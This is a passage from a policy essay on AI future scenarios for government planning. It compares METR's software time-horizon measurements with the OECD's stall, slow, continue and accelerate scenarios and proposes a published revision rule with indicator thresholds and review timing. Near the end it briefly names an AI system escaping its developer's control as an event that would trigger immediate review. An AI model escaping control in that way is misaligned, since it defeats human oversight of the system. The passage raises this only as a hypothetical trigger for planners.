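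A scenario set tests policies better when it includes a favourable scenario, because officials can then see the drawbacks of caution as well as its benefits. A strict limit on the use of AI in hospitals might look sensible in all five of the 2023 scenarios, where the main task is to contain harm. In Augmented Growth, where AI is mostly secure and is transforming public services, the same limit could deprive patients of substantial benefits.

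The new scenario still excludes UK policy, but in it the UK's allies agree on shared safety standards. An official could conclude that the good future will arrive without any effort from Britain. The office notes that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention. Departments should ask how much of Augmented Growth depends on decisions that they or other governments have yet to make.

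### How the OECD's stall scenario has aged

In the OECD's stalled scenario, which is based on evidence up to October 2025, the 50 per cent time horizon for software stays at double GPT-5's 137 minutes, or about four and a half hours. METR's figure in February 2026 was already 12 hours, 2.6 times as long.

The same measurement was also ahead of the other three scenarios. The table shows how long each scenario would take to reach 12 hours, counting from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and allowing seven months for the first doubling. The last column starts from METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, 214 minutes, because the newer set of tasks gives higher results.

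| Scenario | Months to 12 hours, from 137 minutes | Months to 12 hours, from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Never | Never |
| Progress slows | 21 | 14 |
| Progress continues | 17 | 12 |
| Progress accelerates | 16 | 12 |
| Measured | 6 | 6 |

On this measure, AI improved faster over those six months than in any of the OECD's scenarios, including the accelerating one. This doesn't show that the accelerating scenario is coming true. A single model can be ahead of the trend, 12 hours is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and software is the area where AI improves most reliably. The OECD's scenarios also cover robotics and social skills, which a software test can't measure.

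"Stall" can refer to two different claims. One is that AI stopped improving at about its late-2025 level, which the 2026 measurements contradict for software. The other is that AI will stop improving at some higher level before 2030. The same measurements are only weak evidence about this second claim, because a technology can keep improving until shortly before it levels off, as the speed of passenger aircraft did. Most of the causes of a stall that Hobbs and colleagues give could also arise later, including a fall in investment, a shortage of data or computing power, and training methods that stop producing gains.

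The best revision is therefore to keep the stalled scenario and raise its level. The OECD set its plateau by allowing one more doubling from 137 minutes. Doing the same from 12 hours gives a plateau at 24 hours, or three working days. A labour ministry that had prepared for AI limited to half a day's work should test its plans again at the three-day limit, because far more jobs consist of tasks that fit within it.

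### Fixing the rule for revision in advance

Authors who decide when to revise only after seeing the evidence can always find a reason to wait. They should publish a revision rule with the scenarios that states what they will measure, when they will check, and which results will lead to a revision. The thresholds should cover both slow and fast progress. The first threshold in this example comes from Sarma and colleagues, and the others are illustrations.

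| Indicator | Threshold | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI systems substantially automate | More than 50% | Re-examine the assumptions behind every slower scenario |
| Software projects that AI completes four times out of five | 40 hours | Raise the capability level in the slowest scenario |
| Growth in the time horizon over 12 months | Less than one doubling | Write a scenario in which progress stops at the current level |
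| Use of AI by large employers | No increase for a year while capability rises | Add a scenario with high capability and low adoption |

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Checking more often brings more false alarms. With four indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of crossing its threshold by accident at any check, quarterly checks would produce at least one false alarm in 56 per cent of years. Requiring two consecutive results over the threshold cuts that to about 4 per cent at most, if the errors are independent. But it also adds a three-month delay, during which capability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 if it doubled every four months. A sensible compromise is to look more closely within weeks of the first result over the threshold, and to rewrite the scenarios after a second. A serious enough event,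 such as a system escaping its developer's control, should trigger a review at once.

The organisers also need to plan for indicators that stop measuring progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, a test will show almost no progress and could trigger the threshold for a stall while AI is still improving quickly. Before that happens, the organisers should name a harder test and run both on the same systems for a while, so that they can tell whether a change in results comes from AI or from the switch to a new test.

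For a set that runs to 2030, the organisers could check the indicators every quarter and rewrite the scenarios each June, even if no indicator has crossed a threshold. Someone outside the team should confirm the readings, particularly those that companies report about themselves. Each new edition should list what changed and which evidence prompted the change. The old edition should stay online with its original date and predictions so that others can still grade it.
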